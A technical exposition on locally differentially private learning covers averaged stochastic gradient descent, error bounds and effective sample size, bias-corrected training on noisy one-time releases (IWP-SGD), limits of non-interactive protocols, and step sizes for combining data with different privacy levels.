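| 2/3 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| 0.9 | n^(−0.9) | n^(−1) | n^(−0.1) | n^(−0.1) |

For squared distance, the averaged iterate reaches the 1/n rate for every a from 1/2 up to (but not including) 1, without a carefully chosen multiplier. One weight is enough to show why. Suppose the gradient is κ(w − w*), where κ is the curvature, and one report contains the noise ξ. The update moves the weight by −ηξ. Every later step then removes a share ηκ of this displacement, so over the rest of training its contributions to the running sum add up to

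−ηξ · (1 + (1 − ηκ) + (1 − ηκ)² + …) = −ξ/κ

The step size cancels because a larger step causes a larger displacement that disappears proportionally faster, so the noise ξ in each report shifts the average by ξ/(κn). The average contains n independent noise terms of equal weight, and their combined variance is V/(κ²n). The last iterate depends mainly on the most recent 1/(ηκ) reports, and its variance is about ηV/(2κ). With κ = 1, η = 0.01 and 60,000 reports, the last iterate's variance is about 300 times that of the average.

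With several weights, the matrix A of second derivatives at w* replaces κ. Shi and colleagues show that, for a between 1/2 and 1, the averaged iterate is approximately normally distributed around w* with covariance A⁻¹SA⁻¹/n, where S is the covariance of the unperturbed gradients plus that of the privacy noise. *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related result to provide confidence intervals for the weights. The server can compute these in a single pass, so it can report how uncertain the weights are without querying anyone twice.

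The cancellation requires the gradient to be close to linear in w. If the steps shrink too slowly, the weights keep fluctuating far enough from w* for the gradient's curvature to matter. The curvature causes an error that does not average out, so the rate is only n^(−2a) when a is below 1/2. If the steps shrink too fast, the weights take a long time to reach w*, and the poor early iterates remain in the average. In simulations, Shi and colleagues found that the averaged iterate could be farther from the true weights than the last iterate when a was 2/3 or more, even though the averaged iterate has the better convergence rate.

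At a = 1 they give no guarantee, and neither estimate converged in their simulated linear regression with 300,000 people. This is consistent with the bound for ηₜ = 1/(λt), because the speed of convergence depends on the multiplier. With steps of c/t, the squared starting error shrinks only in proportion to t^(−2λc). The simulation used c = 0.2, so if λ, the smallest curvature, were 0.1, the squared starting error would fall by only 40% over 300,000 steps. A multiplier of 1/λ avoids this, but it makes the first noisy steps very large when λ is small.

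The excess-loss rates in the table make the last iterate look worse than it is. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, prove that with a suitable step-size schedule the last iterate reaches a rate of √(log T/T) after T steps on any convex loss with bounded slope, and that no schedule chosen without knowing T can do better. The averaged iterate reaches 1/√T, so its advantage is a factor of √(log T), or about 3.3 for 60,000 steps. Most of the difference between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2) in the table therefore comes from the method of proof. A server that knows in advance how many people will take part can remove even the factor of 3.3 by choosing its step sizes to suit that number.

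Duchi and colleagues tested the averaged iterate in 2016 on a problem with a single weight, the median of 252,540 salaries at the University of California. The loss was the absolute error, whose gradient is +1 or −1, so each report indicated only whether a salary lay above the current estimate. At ε = 1, the expected loss was on average within one dollar of its minimum, compared with about 0.25 dollars without privacy. Randomized response at ε = 1 raises the squared length of a report from 1 to 4.7, which roughly agrees with the increase in excess loss of up to four times. Adding Laplace noise to the salaries themselves and taking the median of the results gave an excess loss at least six times as high.

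In more recent tests, Shi and colleagues trained a linear regression on 800,000 synthetic insurance records with Gaussian noise. When μ was 1 or more, the error was close to that of training without privacy. But μ = 1 corresponds to ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, so the tests do not show that training works as well at ε = 1.

### Upper and lower bounds on the error

The covariance formula leads directly to an upper bound. With half-sphere sampling, a report has squared length B², which is about 2πd/ε² for small ε. Multiplying by A⁻¹ on both sides increases the total variance by at most the square of 1/κ, where κ is now the smallest curvature in any direction. The squared error of the averaged iterate is therefore at most about

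(1/κ²) · 2πd/(nε²)

For data in a ball of radius 1, Duchi and colleagues summarize this as an error of order d/(nε²) times the squared inverse curvature. The result is asymptotic, so it holds once n is large enough for the weights to settle near w*.

They also prove a lower bound for logistic regression when every feature is +1 or −1. For any locally private protocol in which each person reports once, and any way of computing weights from the reports, some distribution of the data makes the expected squared error at least

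d²/(4n(e^ε − 1)²)

unless this exceeds d/4, in which case the bound is d/4. For small ε, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so the error must grow as d²/(nε²).

The upper bound has a factor of d and the lower bound a factor of d² because they refer to features of different sizes. The upper bound is for feature vectors of length 1, while the lower bound is for vectors of d features that are each +1 or −1, which have length √d. Gradients for these longer vectors can be √d long, so V grows by a factor of d and the upper bound becomes d²/(nε²). When the features are independent and the true weights are near zero, the curvature is 1/4 in every direction, so it adds no further dependence on d.

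Dividing the features by √d to fit them into the unit ball does not avoid the extra factor. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so for feature vectors of length at most 1, the curvatures along d orthogonal directions sum to at most 1/4. Without regularization, the smallest curvature is therefore at most 1/(4d), and 1/κ² is at least 16d². The weights also become √d times as large because the features have shrunk. After allowing for this, the error is again of order d²/(nε²). The unit-ball bound of d/(nε²) is correct, but treating the curvature as a constant hides part of the error's dependence on d.

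### Why no private method can avoid the extra factor of d

The proof of the lower bound reduces estimation to guessing the signs of the weights. It uses 2^d possible populations, one for each way of setting every true weight to +s or −s, where s is a small number. An estimate with the wrong sign for a weight is off by at least s in that weight, so its squared error is at least s² times the number of wrong signs. If the reports contain too little information to determine the signs, the error must be large.

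How much a report can reveal follows from Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*. They measure how easily one can tell two distributions apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Divergences add up over independent observations, and reliable discrimination takes a total of around 1. Their theorem covers any two populations P₁ and P₂ and any private report. It limits the sum of the divergences in the two directions to

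min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · ‖P₁ − P₂‖²

where ‖P₁ − P₂‖ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations assign to any event. The factor e^ε − 1 appears because the probability of a report varies by at most e^ε between records. The part that all records have in common carries no information, which leaves a variable part at most e^ε − 1 times as large.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to know whether 50% or 60% of a population would truthfully answer "yes". Each honest answer contributes a divergence of about 0.04, so 25 answers bring the total to 1. At ε = 0.25, each private answer contributes at most 0.0013, so the analyst needs at least 750 answers to reach the same total.

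Applying this result to each weight separately would give a lower bound of order d/(nε²). The additional factor of d arises because each report has to carry information about all the weights. An unperturbed record with d features of +1 or −1 gives a little information about every sign, and what it gives about one doesn't reduce what it gives about the others. A private report conveys roughly one noisy yes-or-no answer about the record. That answer can depend strongly on one feature or weakly on many, but the squares of its correlations with d independent features add up to at most 1. Duchi and colleagues use this to show that the sum of the divergences for all d signs is at most n(e^ε − 1)²s².

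Setting s² = d/(n(e^ε − 1)²) makes the total divergence equal to d, an average of 1 per sign. Assouad's method then gives a lower bound on the squared error of ds²/4 = d²/(4n(e^ε − 1)²).

This proof covers protocols like the one-pass algorithm, in which each question may depend on all earlier reports but each person answers at most once. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (2019) extends lower bounds of this kind to arbitrary interaction, in which the server may question the same people any number of times. Therefore, neither choosing better questions nor grouping the reports into batches can remove the dependence on d and ε in general.

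### The effective sample size

Without privacy, the best estimate from n′ people in the same logistic problem has a squared error of order d/n′. Setting this equal to d²/(nε²) gives

n′ = nε²/d

The effective sample size is the number of unperturbed examples that would give about the same accuracy as n private ones. With 60,000 people and 15 weights, the effective sample size is 4,000 at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 0.5. Halving ε reduces it by three quarters, as does using four times as many features.

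The same ratio applies when the objective is not strongly convex. If the training starts at a distance of at most R from w*, then summing the expanded square over all n steps, with λ = 0 and a constant step size, bounds the excess risk of the averaged iterate by

R²/(2ηn) + η(1 + V)/2

The best step size is R/√(n(1 + V)), which gives the bound R√((1 + V)/n). Without noise the bound is R/√n, so n private reports give the same bound as n/(1 + V) unperturbed ones. For half-sphere sampling, V is proportional to d/ε². In *Privacy Aware Learning*, Duchi and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor for broad classes of convex losses.

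That constant makes a large difference in practice. With V of about 106, the last calculation makes 60,000 people equivalent to about 560 unperturbed examples, not 4,000. The covariance formula gives a more direct comparison when the features are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the true weights are near zero. Every unperturbed gradient then has a squared length of d/4, and the averaged iterate's squared error is 16 · (d/4)/n, or 0.001. Every private report has a squared length of dB², or about 1,600, which gives a squared error of 0.43. Privacy therefore multiplies the squared error by 427, so reports from 60,000 people give about the same accuracy as 140 unperturbed examples.

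| Basis of the estimate, for n = 60,000 and d = 15 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling rule, nε²/d | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Excess-risk bound with half-sphere sampling | 560 | 160 |
| Logistic regression with ±1 features and weights near zero | 140 | 40 |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from a factor of about 2π due to half-sphere sampling and a further factor of 4 due to gradient length. The noise must be large enough to hide the longest possible gradients, but the gradients in this example are only half that long.

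The lower bound shows how the error scales with n, d and ε, but it gives no useful figure for a particular data set. For this example at ε = 1, it allows a squared error of 0.0003, which is less than the error without any privacy, so it does not rule out a much better method. A better randomizer would close little of the gap between the bound and the method's actual error, since even PrivUnit is only slightly better than half-sphere sampling at ε = 1. The rule nε²/d is therefore reliable for comparing settings, such as ε = 1 with ε = 0.5, but it can overstate what a given number of private reports is worth by a factor of 25 or more.

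## Training on examples that were perturbed once

With gradient queries, people must answer one after another while training is under way. Alternatively, each person can release a noisy copy of their features and label once, and anyone can train on the copies later. Duchi and colleagues call such a protocol non-interactive, meaning that the distribution of each report depends only on that person's record, not on other people's reports.

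In *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues (2026) study releases in which the device perturbs the features and the label separately. It adds Gaussian noise z with variance σ² to each feature, giving x̃ = x + z, and applies randomized response to the label, giving ỹ. If the features use a privacy parameter of ε₁ and the label uses ε₂, the whole release has ε = ε₁ + ε₂, along with the small δ that Gaussian noise requires. With ε = 2 divided equally and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula gives σ² ≈ 94, and the device reports the true label with probability 73%. The noise in each feature then has a standard deviation of 9.7, while the whole feature vector has length at most 1.

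This method is much easier to run because each device sends d + 1 numbers at any convenient time and needs nothing back from the server, so 60,000 people can report at once. Wang, Gaboardi and colleagues (2020) point to this simplicity and to the short network delays in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Non-interactive Local Model of Differential Privacy*. They also note that Google and Apple both chose one-round protocols to collect statistics from Chrome and iOS 10.

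An analyst can also reuse the noisy copies, changing the loss or the regularization as often as they like, because no calculation on a copy can weaken its privacy guarantee. A noisy gradient carries information about only one loss at one set of weights, so training a second model with gradients requires new queries and a new share of everyone's privacy budget. The disadvantage of noisy copies is that the noise has to hide the whole record, including the parts that a particular classifier would never use.

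### Why ordinary training finds the wrong classifier

The squared loss, ½(w·x − y)², shows the problem most clearly because the effect of the noise on it has an exact formula. Suppose the labels are correct and only the features are noisy. Averaged over the noise, the loss becomes

E ½(w·(x + z) − y)² = ½(w·x − y)² + (σ²/2)‖w‖²

The extra term is the usual regularization with λ = σ². It is the same for every record, so it does not shrink as more people take part.

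The label flips have a milder effect. A reported label has the average value y(e^(ε₂) − 1)/(e^(ε₂) + 1), or 0.462y at ε₂ = 1. Let A be the population average of xxᵀ and c the average of yx. Training on true data converges to w* = A⁻¹c, and training on the noisy copies converges to

0.462 · (A + σ²I)⁻¹c

The factor of 0.462 shrinks all the weights equally, so it doesn't change any predicted labels. The feature noise changes the direction of the weights. When σ² is much larger than the entries of A, the matrix A + σ²I is almost a multiple of the identity, and the weights point along c. The classifier then doesn't account for the correlations between features.

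Suppose half of a population has the features (0.8, 0.6) and the other half (0.6, 0.8). In the first group 90% have the label +1, and in the second group 30% do. (Adding people with the opposite features and labels would change nothing.) The best weights for the squared loss are (3.14, −2.86), which give the first group a positive score and the second a negative one. This classifier is wrong for 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, a classification error of 20%. With σ² = 94, ordinary training on the noisy copies converges to weights of about (0.0010, 0.0004). The resulting classifier labels everyone +1, so it is wrong for 10% of the first group and 70% of the second, an error of 40% however many people take part. In this example, any σ² above 0.043 causes this mistake.

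This classifier's direction is the best one for the squared loss if the classifier will only be applied to noisy features. The classifier is wrong for someone who wants to apply it to true features, for example on their own device.

For the logistic loss, the effect of the noise depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its variance, and no single regularization term describes it. Kim, Yun and Jang (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Information*, show this by expanding the loss around a zero score, which gives terms in the fourth and higher powers of the score. They construct two noise distributions with the same variance that lead to different optimal losses, and another pair in which the distribution with the smaller variance gives the higher loss. Their learner predicts from noisy features, but the higher-order terms distort training in the same way when the classifier will be applied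 to true features.

### The transform and its inverse

Dufraiche and colleagues describe the bias for a wide class of losses by treating the noise as an operation on functions. For a function f of the features, let

W[f](x) = E f(x + z)

This is the Weierstrass transform, which blurs f in the same way that heat spreads. If f is the initial temperature at each point, W[f] is the temperature after a time of σ²/2. The heat equation then gives the series

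W[f] = f + (σ²/2)Δf + (σ⁴/8)Δ²f + …

where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each feature. The general term is σ^(2k)Δᵏf/(2ᵏk!). For the squared loss, Δf is ‖w‖² and all later terms are zero, which reproduces the regularization term above. In 1995 Christopher Bishop had shown that small amounts of feature noise act approximately as regularization, and Dufraiche and colleagues recover that result by stopping after the first correction.

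The inverse transform runs the heat equation backwards, so the signs alternate:

W⁻¹[f] = f − (σ²/2)Δf + (σ⁴/8)Δ²f − …

An analyst who evaluates W⁻¹[f] at the noisy features gets a value whose mean is f at the true ones. A similar correction works for the labels. If g(y) is any quantity that depends on the label, then

(e^(ε₂) g(ỹ) − g(−ỹ)) / (e^(ε₂) − 1)

has the mean g(y). At ε₂ = 1, this is 1.58 times the value for the reported label minus 0.58 times the value for the opposite label.

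Applying both corrections to the gradient of the squared loss gives

(w·x̃)x̃ − kỹx̃ − σ²w, with k = (e^(ε₂) + 1)/(e^(ε₂) − 1)

At ε₂ = 1, k is 2.16, which undoes the factor of 0.462. The last term acts as regularization with a negative constant, cancelling the regularization that the noise adds. Averaged over the population, this expression equals the true gradient, Aw − c, so training in the two-group example moves toward (3.14, −2.86). The algorithm, which Dufraiche and colleagues call IWP-SGD, is otherwise ordinary one-pass stochastic gradient descent.

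*Collect at Once, Use Effectively* (Zheng, Mou and Wang, 2017) had already used this subtraction for the squared loss. The server adds up x̃x̃ᵀ over all n people, subtracts nσ²I, and removes any negative eigenvalues from the result. The last step is necessary because the subtraction is correct only on average. With few people or heavy noise, the corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues, and the objective then has no minimum.

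The inverse series works only if the iterated Laplacians Δᵏf grow no faster than Kᵏk! for some constant K and σ² is below 1/K. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines qualify, but the logistic loss does not. Its derivatives of order 2k grow roughly as (2k)!/π^(2k), so the series diverges.

No other exact correction exists for the logistic gradient under Gaussian noise, because averaging any function over Gaussian noise gives a function that extends smoothly to complex scores, while the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−m)) becomes infinite at m = iπ. An analyst can only approximate the correction. Dufraiche and colleagues use the first few terms of the series, choosing the number of terms that gives the smallest estimated bias.

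Laplace noise, on the other hand, allows an exact correction. Torres (2026), in *Tweedie Calculus*, derives it for a single noisy number. If the noise has scale b, the corrected version of f is

f − b²f″

This agrees with a formula from *Debiasing Functions of Private Statistics in Postprocessing* (2025). The formula holds for any twice-differentiable function that does not grow too fast, including the logistic loss. With independent noise on each of d features, however, the analyst has to apply the correction once per feature. This produces derivatives up to order 2d, multiplied by powers of b up to b^(2d), so the exact correction is practical only with very few features or weak noise.

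### What the correction costs

Removing the bias makes each gradient noisier. Dufraiche and colleagues bound the variance of a corrected gradient by

G²(σ² + 4q(1 + σ²)), with q = e^(ε₂)/(e^(ε₂) − 1)²

where G limits both the length of the true gradient and the rate at which the corrected gradient changes with the features. The first σ² comes from the feature noise, 4q from the label flips, and 4qσ² from the two together. At ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 the bound is about 443G².

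This bound is too low for the squared loss. The proof takes G as a maximum over the true features but applies it to noisy features, which can lie far outside the true range. For example, suppose there is one feature, with w = 1, x = 0, σ² = 94 and no label noise. If the weight and the feature both lie between −1 and 1, G is 3 and the bound is about 850. But the variance of the corrected gradient, z² − yz − σ², is 2σ⁴ + σ², or about 17,700.

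With d features, the corrected gradient multiplies noisy features by each other, which adds (d + 1)σ⁴‖w‖² to its variance. Because σ² is proportional to 1/ε₁², this term grows as 1/ε₁⁴. Halving the privacy parameter ε₁ multiplies the term by 16, whereas the variance of a noisy gradient grows by a factor of about 4.

For 15 features, ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 and weights of length 1, the noise in a corrected gradient has an expected squared length of about 150,000. For a gradient query at ε = 2, the squared-loss gradient has length at most 2 in this case, so a report by half-sphere sampling has a squared length of about 157. The error bounds for stochastic gradient descent are proportional to these variances, so the one-time release would need roughly a thousand times as many people to reach the same bound. If the weights are close to zero, it would need about 40 times as many.

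An analyst who needs only the squared loss can avoid the σ⁴ term by giving up some reusability. The squared loss requires only the averages of the products xxᵀ and yx, so people can release noisy versions of these products instead of noisy features. The noise is then never multiplied by itself.

The convergence theorem for IWP-SGD has several conditions. The loss must be one that the inverse series can handle at the given σ², the weights must stay in a bounded set, and the expected loss must be smooth and strongly convex, with a curvature of at least κ. With a step size of about log(n)/(κn), the expected squared distance between the last iterate and w* is then of order

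(variance of one corrected gradient)/(κ²n)

up to logarithmic factors. The mistake in the variance bound changes the constant but not the 1/n rate, because the variance stays finite while the weights are bounded. The rate matches that of gradient queries. Averaging corrected gradients in batches makes each update less noisy but, as Dufraiche and colleagues remark, hardly reduces the number of records needed.

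### Experiments on synthetic and census data

Dufraiche and colleagues tested the method on linear classifiers with the exponential loss, e^(−y w·x), plus regularization. They compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the true data with both ordinary stochastic gradient descent and IWP-SGD on the noisy copies.

The synthetic tests used one million examples, with 2 features at ε = 2 and with 10 features at ε = 5. On average over 100 random draws of the data and noise, ordinary training on noisy copies converged to a different model than training on the true data did. The loss of IWP-SGD followed the loss curve for training on the true data.

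The census tests used ε = 2 and a few features, such as age, education and weekly working hours. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, from 668,859 records, and the other was to predict health insurance coverage, from 883,984 records. Both used four fifths of the records for training. Ordinary training on noisy copies again converged to a worse model. IWP-SGD came close to the loss on true data but did not reach it.

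Dufraiche and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by averaging the final weights over the 100 draws of the noise. The averaged model had the same loss as the model trained on true data, so the gap came from variance rather than bias. A real server could not close the gap this way, because each person releases only one noisy copy of their example.

The strong regularization limits the conclusions we can draw from these results. The synthetic tests used λ = 5 and the census tests λ = 10, which keeps the weight vector very short. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the best weight vector for λ = 10 has length at most 0.1. The length matters because the mean square of the corrected exponential loss is e^(σ²‖w‖²) times the square of the true loss. With σ² = 94, this factor is about 2.6 for a weight vector of length 0.1 and more than 10⁴⁰ for one of length 1.

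Strong regularization also hides much of the harm that the bias does to classification. In the two-group example, λ = 10 would raise the squared-loss classifier's classification error from 20% to 40% even on true data. A test with strong regularization can show that IWP-SGD recovers the intended optimum, but may show little about how many labels the correction would fix under weaker regularization. None of the tests compared IWP-SGD with gradient queries. Further tests, with an approximate correction for the logistic loss and an exact one for linear regression on income, gave similar results.

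Torres tested bias correction in a different kind of model, using the true housing counts of 232,212 census blocks in New York State. Torres generated an outcome that depended on the counts with a slope of 0.20, then added simulated noise like the Census Bureau's. Without a correction, the estimated slopes were too low on average in 59 of the 62 counties. The correction reduced the median absolute bias from 0.038 to 0.0001 and the median root-mean-square error from 0.038 to 0.006, but made the estimates vary more in every county.

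The noise in that exercise was much weaker than local privacy requires. Its standard deviation was between 0.05 and 1.42 times that of the housing counts, while the ratio for the release described above is at least 9.7. Torres also found that the correction can fail when the analyst assumes the wrong noise distribution, even one with the right variance. This risk is smaller under local privacy because the designer chooses the noise, but the correction would also have to account for any rounding or clipping of the reports.

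### What one round of reports cannot do efficiently

Before IWP-SGD, researchers used polynomials to handle losses such as the logistic loss. Zheng and colleagues use a polynomial in the score w·x to approximate the factor that multiplies the feature vector in the gradient. To estimate (w·x)ᵏ without bias, the server computes a score from each of k independent noisy copies of the same person's features and multiplies the scores together. Because the noise is independent across copies, the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

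A polynomial of degree p requires p(p + 1)/2 copies of the features for the powers, one more for the direction of the gradient, and p + 1 copies of the label, and all of these share one privacy budget. With p = 3 and ε = 2, each of the six copies for the powers gets ε = 1/6, so the noise in each feature has a variance of at least 3,400. If the weights have length 1, the noise in the estimate of (w·x)³ has a variance of about 4 × 10¹⁰. A higher degree reduces the approximation bias but increases this variance. IWP-SGD needs only one copy and has no approximation error for the losses it can handle exactly.

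The table compares how many people different methods need to reach an excess risk of α. Most of the figures come from a list by Wang, Gaboardi and colleagues. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and assume that the feature and weight vectors have norm at most 1.

| Loss | How people report | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss with slope at most 1 | One gradient query each, in sequence | d/(ε²α²) |
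| Squared loss | One round | d/(ε²α²) |
| Logistic and similar smooth losses | One round | More than any fixed power of 1/α, but less than exponential in 1/α |
| Hinge loss | One round | d · (1/(αε))^(O(1/α³)) |
| Any convex loss with slope at most 1 | One round | 2^d/(ε²α^(d+1)) |

With 15 features, ε = 1 and α = 0.1, the formula for gradient queries gives 1,500 people and the formula in the last row gives about 3 × 10²⁰. The general one-round method has to learn the loss over the whole space of possible weights because it cannot use early reports to narrow the search. The bound for the hinge loss avoids the exponential dependence on d but has an exponent of order 1,000 at α = 0.1. *Noninteractive Locally Private Learning of Linear Models via Polynomial Approximations* (2018) originally gave a much smaller number for all such linear models, but its authors later confirmed a mistake in the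 analysis.

The mistake came to light through a lower bound. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, consider data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly with a relative margin of γ. This means that y(w·x) is at least γ‖w‖‖x‖ for every example. Large margins usually make learning easy. With about 1/γ² rounds of questions, a locally private algorithm can learn such a classifier from a number of people that is polynomial in 1/γ, 1/ε and 1/α, where α is now the classification error. Without interaction, even a classification error slightly below 50% can require exponentially many people. For any fixed r between 0 and 1 and enough features, an error of at most

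1/2 − γ^(1−r)

requires at least exp(Cγ^(−2r/5))/e^(2ε) people, where C depends only on r. An efficient one-round method can reach an error of 1/2 minus a multiple of γ, so the bound leaves almost no room for improvement.

The proof uses pairs of populations that a linear classifier can nearly separate with a large margin, even though their low-order averages, such as the means of single features and of products of a few features, are almost equal. Questions chosen in advance mostly detect differences in such averages, so the server would have to guess a question that depends on the unknown classifier. An interactive algorithm can work towards that question step by step. The earlier *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) proved an exponential gap for linear classifiers in general, including those with tiny margins, which are rarer in practice.

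Dagan and Feldman extend their result to the minimization of convex losses. For some smooth, strongly convex functions of the margin, any one-round method needs a number of people exponential in a power of d or of 1/α. The 1/n rate of IWP-SGD is consistent with this result because its constant can be exponentially large. With the exponential loss, classifying data with a relative margin of γ almost perfectly may require a weight vector with a norm of about 1/γ, and the factor e^(σ²‖w‖²) then grows as e^(σ²/γ²). The squared loss avoids such factors, but the weights that minimize it may not make the fewest mistakes.

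These lower bounds concern the hardest populations, so they do not rule out good results on ordinary data with a few features. They also assume that the server has no prior information about the features. Dagan and Feldman point out that efficient one-round methods for large-margin classifiers exist when the server has public unlabelled data. They left open whether a few rounds would be enough without such data, since the interactive methods known in 2019 needed a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the difficulty of the problem.

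## Combining people or institutions with different privacy levels

A server may train on gradients reported by two hospitals, one that promises its patients ε = 1 and another that promises ε = 10. With radial noise, V is proportional to 1/ε², so each report from the first hospital has 100 times the noise variance of a report from the second. The server has to decide how far each report should move the weights, and whether to use the noisier hospital's reports at all.

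### Two hospitals, one classifier

Song and colleagues analysed this case for linear classifiers trained on gradients with radial noise. At each step the server requests a noisy gradient at the current weights from one hospital. The hospital computes the gradient for a patient it has not used before and adds noise that matches its own ε. Each hospital has a noise level Γ. Its noisy gradients are correct on average, and their expected squared length, including the regularization term, is at most Γ². With radial noise, Γ² = 4 + V.

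The model also covers labels of uneven quality, such as a small set from experts and a large one from a crowd, because it does not depend on the source of the noise. If a share p of the labels is flipped at random, the corrected gradient has Γ² = 3 + 1/(1 − 2p)². When 40% of the labels are wrong, Γ² is 28, compared with 964 for radial noise at ε = 1 with 15 weights.

The error recursion shows why the step size should depend on the noise level. When Γ² replaces 4 + V in the recursion, the bound on the expected squared distance D falls most if η = λD/Γ². At any point in training, a report with 100 times the Γ² should therefore get a step size one hundredth as large.

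### Which hospital should go first

If the server ignores this and uses the same schedule, c/t, for both hospitals, the order in which it uses them matters. Song and colleagues prove this for the linear loss −y(w·x) with regularization, because the effect of each report then has an exact formula. The noise in report t first moves the weights by c/t times its own length. Each later step s multiplies that displacement by 1 − cλ/s. After T steps, the multiplier on the noise is close to

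(c/T) · (t/T)^(cλ − 1)

When c is below 1/λ, the exponent is negative and the earliest reports have the largest multipliers, because later steps are too small to remove the early noise. When c is above 1/λ, the latest reports do. When c equals 1/λ, all reports have the same multiplier, so their order doesn't matter.

The expected squared effect of the noise is the sum of each report's V times its squared multiplier. This sum is smallest when the noisiest reports have the smallest multipliers. The server should therefore use the cleaner data first if c < 1/λ and last if c > 1/λ. Mixing the data randomly gives a sum between those of the two orders.

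With 60,000 patients, a tenth of them in the cleaner hospital, the order in which the hospitals' data are used can matter a great deal. At c = 1/(2λ), using the clean data first cuts the noisy hospital's contribution to the error by about 80% compared with using it last. At c = 2/λ, using the clean data last cuts that contribution by 27% compared with using it first.

The theorem compares a private run with the same run without privacy noise, so it does not show how far either run ends up from the best weights. Its proof also leaves out the step that moves the weights back into the ball.

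### Why weights matter more than order

Even in the best order, a common step size gives the noisy reports too much influence. This is easy to measure for the linear loss, because its best weights are the average of yx divided by λ, so training amounts to estimating a mean. With c = 1/λ, the server computes a plain average of all the reports, but the most accurate average would weight each report by 1/V, which is proportional to ε².

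The table compares the two for 6,000 patients at ε = 10 and 54,000 at a lower ε. It shows the squared error from privacy noise, relative to using only the 6,000 reports at ε = 10.

| ε of the noisier hospital | Equal weights | Weights proportional to ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding 54,000 patients at ε = 1 makes the error nine times as large if all patients are weighted equally. With the right weights, the added patients reduce the error, but only as much as 540 more patients at ε = 10 would.

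The weighted average that *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* proves optimal for half-sphere sampling also uses weights proportional to εᵢ². If every εᵢ and the length of every vector are at most 1, its squared error is, with probability at least 1 − β, of order

(d + log(1/β)) / Σ εᵢ²

The effective sample size thus changes from nε²/d to Σεᵢ²/d, so one person with ε = 1 counts as much as 100 people with ε = 0.1.

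Stochastic gradient descent can apply these weights through its step size. For the linear loss, a step size of εₜ²/(λ(ε₁² + … + εₜ²)) keeps the model equal to the weighted average of all reports so far, so their order no longer matters. If everyone has the same ε, this is the usual step size of 1/(λt).

### Choosing two step sizes

Song and colleagues keep the c/t schedule but allow a different constant for each hospital. If a share β of the patients belongs to the hospital that goes first, the leading terms of their bound on the expected squared distance to w* are

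(4/T) · [ Γ₁² β^(2λc₂ − 1) c₁²/(2λc₁ − 1) + Γ₂² (1 − β^(2λc₂ − 1)) c₂²/(2λc₂ − 1) ]

provided that c₁ is above 1/(2λ) and c₂ is not exactly 1/(2λ). The first term is the part of the first hospital's error that survives the second phase, and it falls as c₂ grows. The second term is the noise that the second hospital adds, which rises with c₂.

The procedure for choosing the constants minimizes this bound:

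1. Set c₁ = 1/λ, which minimizes c₁²/(2λc₁ − 1) whatever the noise levels are.
2. Find the best c₂ numerically.
3. Repeat the calculation with the hospitals in the opposite order, and keep the order with the lower bound.

The minimized bound is never worse than the bound for ignoring the second hospital (c₂ = 0) or using a single step size (c₂ = c₁), because the minimization includes both choices. When one hospital is much noisier than the other, the clean hospital should go first, and the best c₂ is then roughly proportional to (Γ_C/Γ_N)², where C stands for the clean hospital and N for the noisy one. In the opposite order, the bound grows with the logarithm of Γ_N/Γ_C and becomes worse than the bound for clean data alone. When the difference in noise is smaller, putting the noisy hospital first may be better. If the clean hospital has a tenth of the patients, the preferred order switches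 when Γ_N² is about 27 times Γ_C².

### The 2015 experiments

Song and colleagues tested these results on two data sets, using logistic regression with λ = 0.001. The first was MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which they reduced from 784 dimensions to 25 with random projections. The classifier had to tell the digit 1 from all others. The second was Covertype, 500,000 forest-cover records with 54 features, in which the classifier had to recognize one type of cover. A tenth of each data set was clean, with ε = 10, and each update averaged 50 noisy gradients.

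In the first test, the noisier data had ε = 3 and c varied. As predicted, using the clean data first gave the best final objective value when c was below 1/λ, and using the noisy data first gave the best value when c was above it. The theorem's conclusion therefore also held for the logistic loss, although the proof covers only the linear loss.

The second test varied the ε of the noisier data from 1 to 10 and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Using two step sizes gave a lower objective than using a single optimized step size with the data in either order, and the advantage shrank as the two privacy levels approached each other. For moderate and high ε, using two step sizes was also better than using clean data alone. At the lowest ε, clean data alone did slightly better, which contradicts the theory that noisy data can always help.

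To find the reason, Song and colleagues fixed c₁ at 1/λ and tried many values of c₂, with the noisier data at ε = 2 for MNIST and ε = 1 for Covertype. On both datasets, training with some value of c₂ worked better than training on clean data alone, but the procedure had picked a different value. They attribute this to the noise levels in the bound. The 4 in Γ² = 4 + V allows for the longest possible gradient and weight vector, but typical ones are much shorter.

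For Covertype with batches of 50, the formula gives Γ² of about 242 for the noisy data and 6.4 for the clean data, a ratio of 38. The ratio for the privacy noise alone is 100. With the clean data first, minimizing the bound gives c₂ = 0.068/λ for a ratio of 38 and 0.026/λ for a ratio of 100, so the procedure may have used steps more than twice as long as it should. In the experiments, the best c₂ always lay between the values from these two calculations. Song and colleagues recommend computing both and searching the interval.

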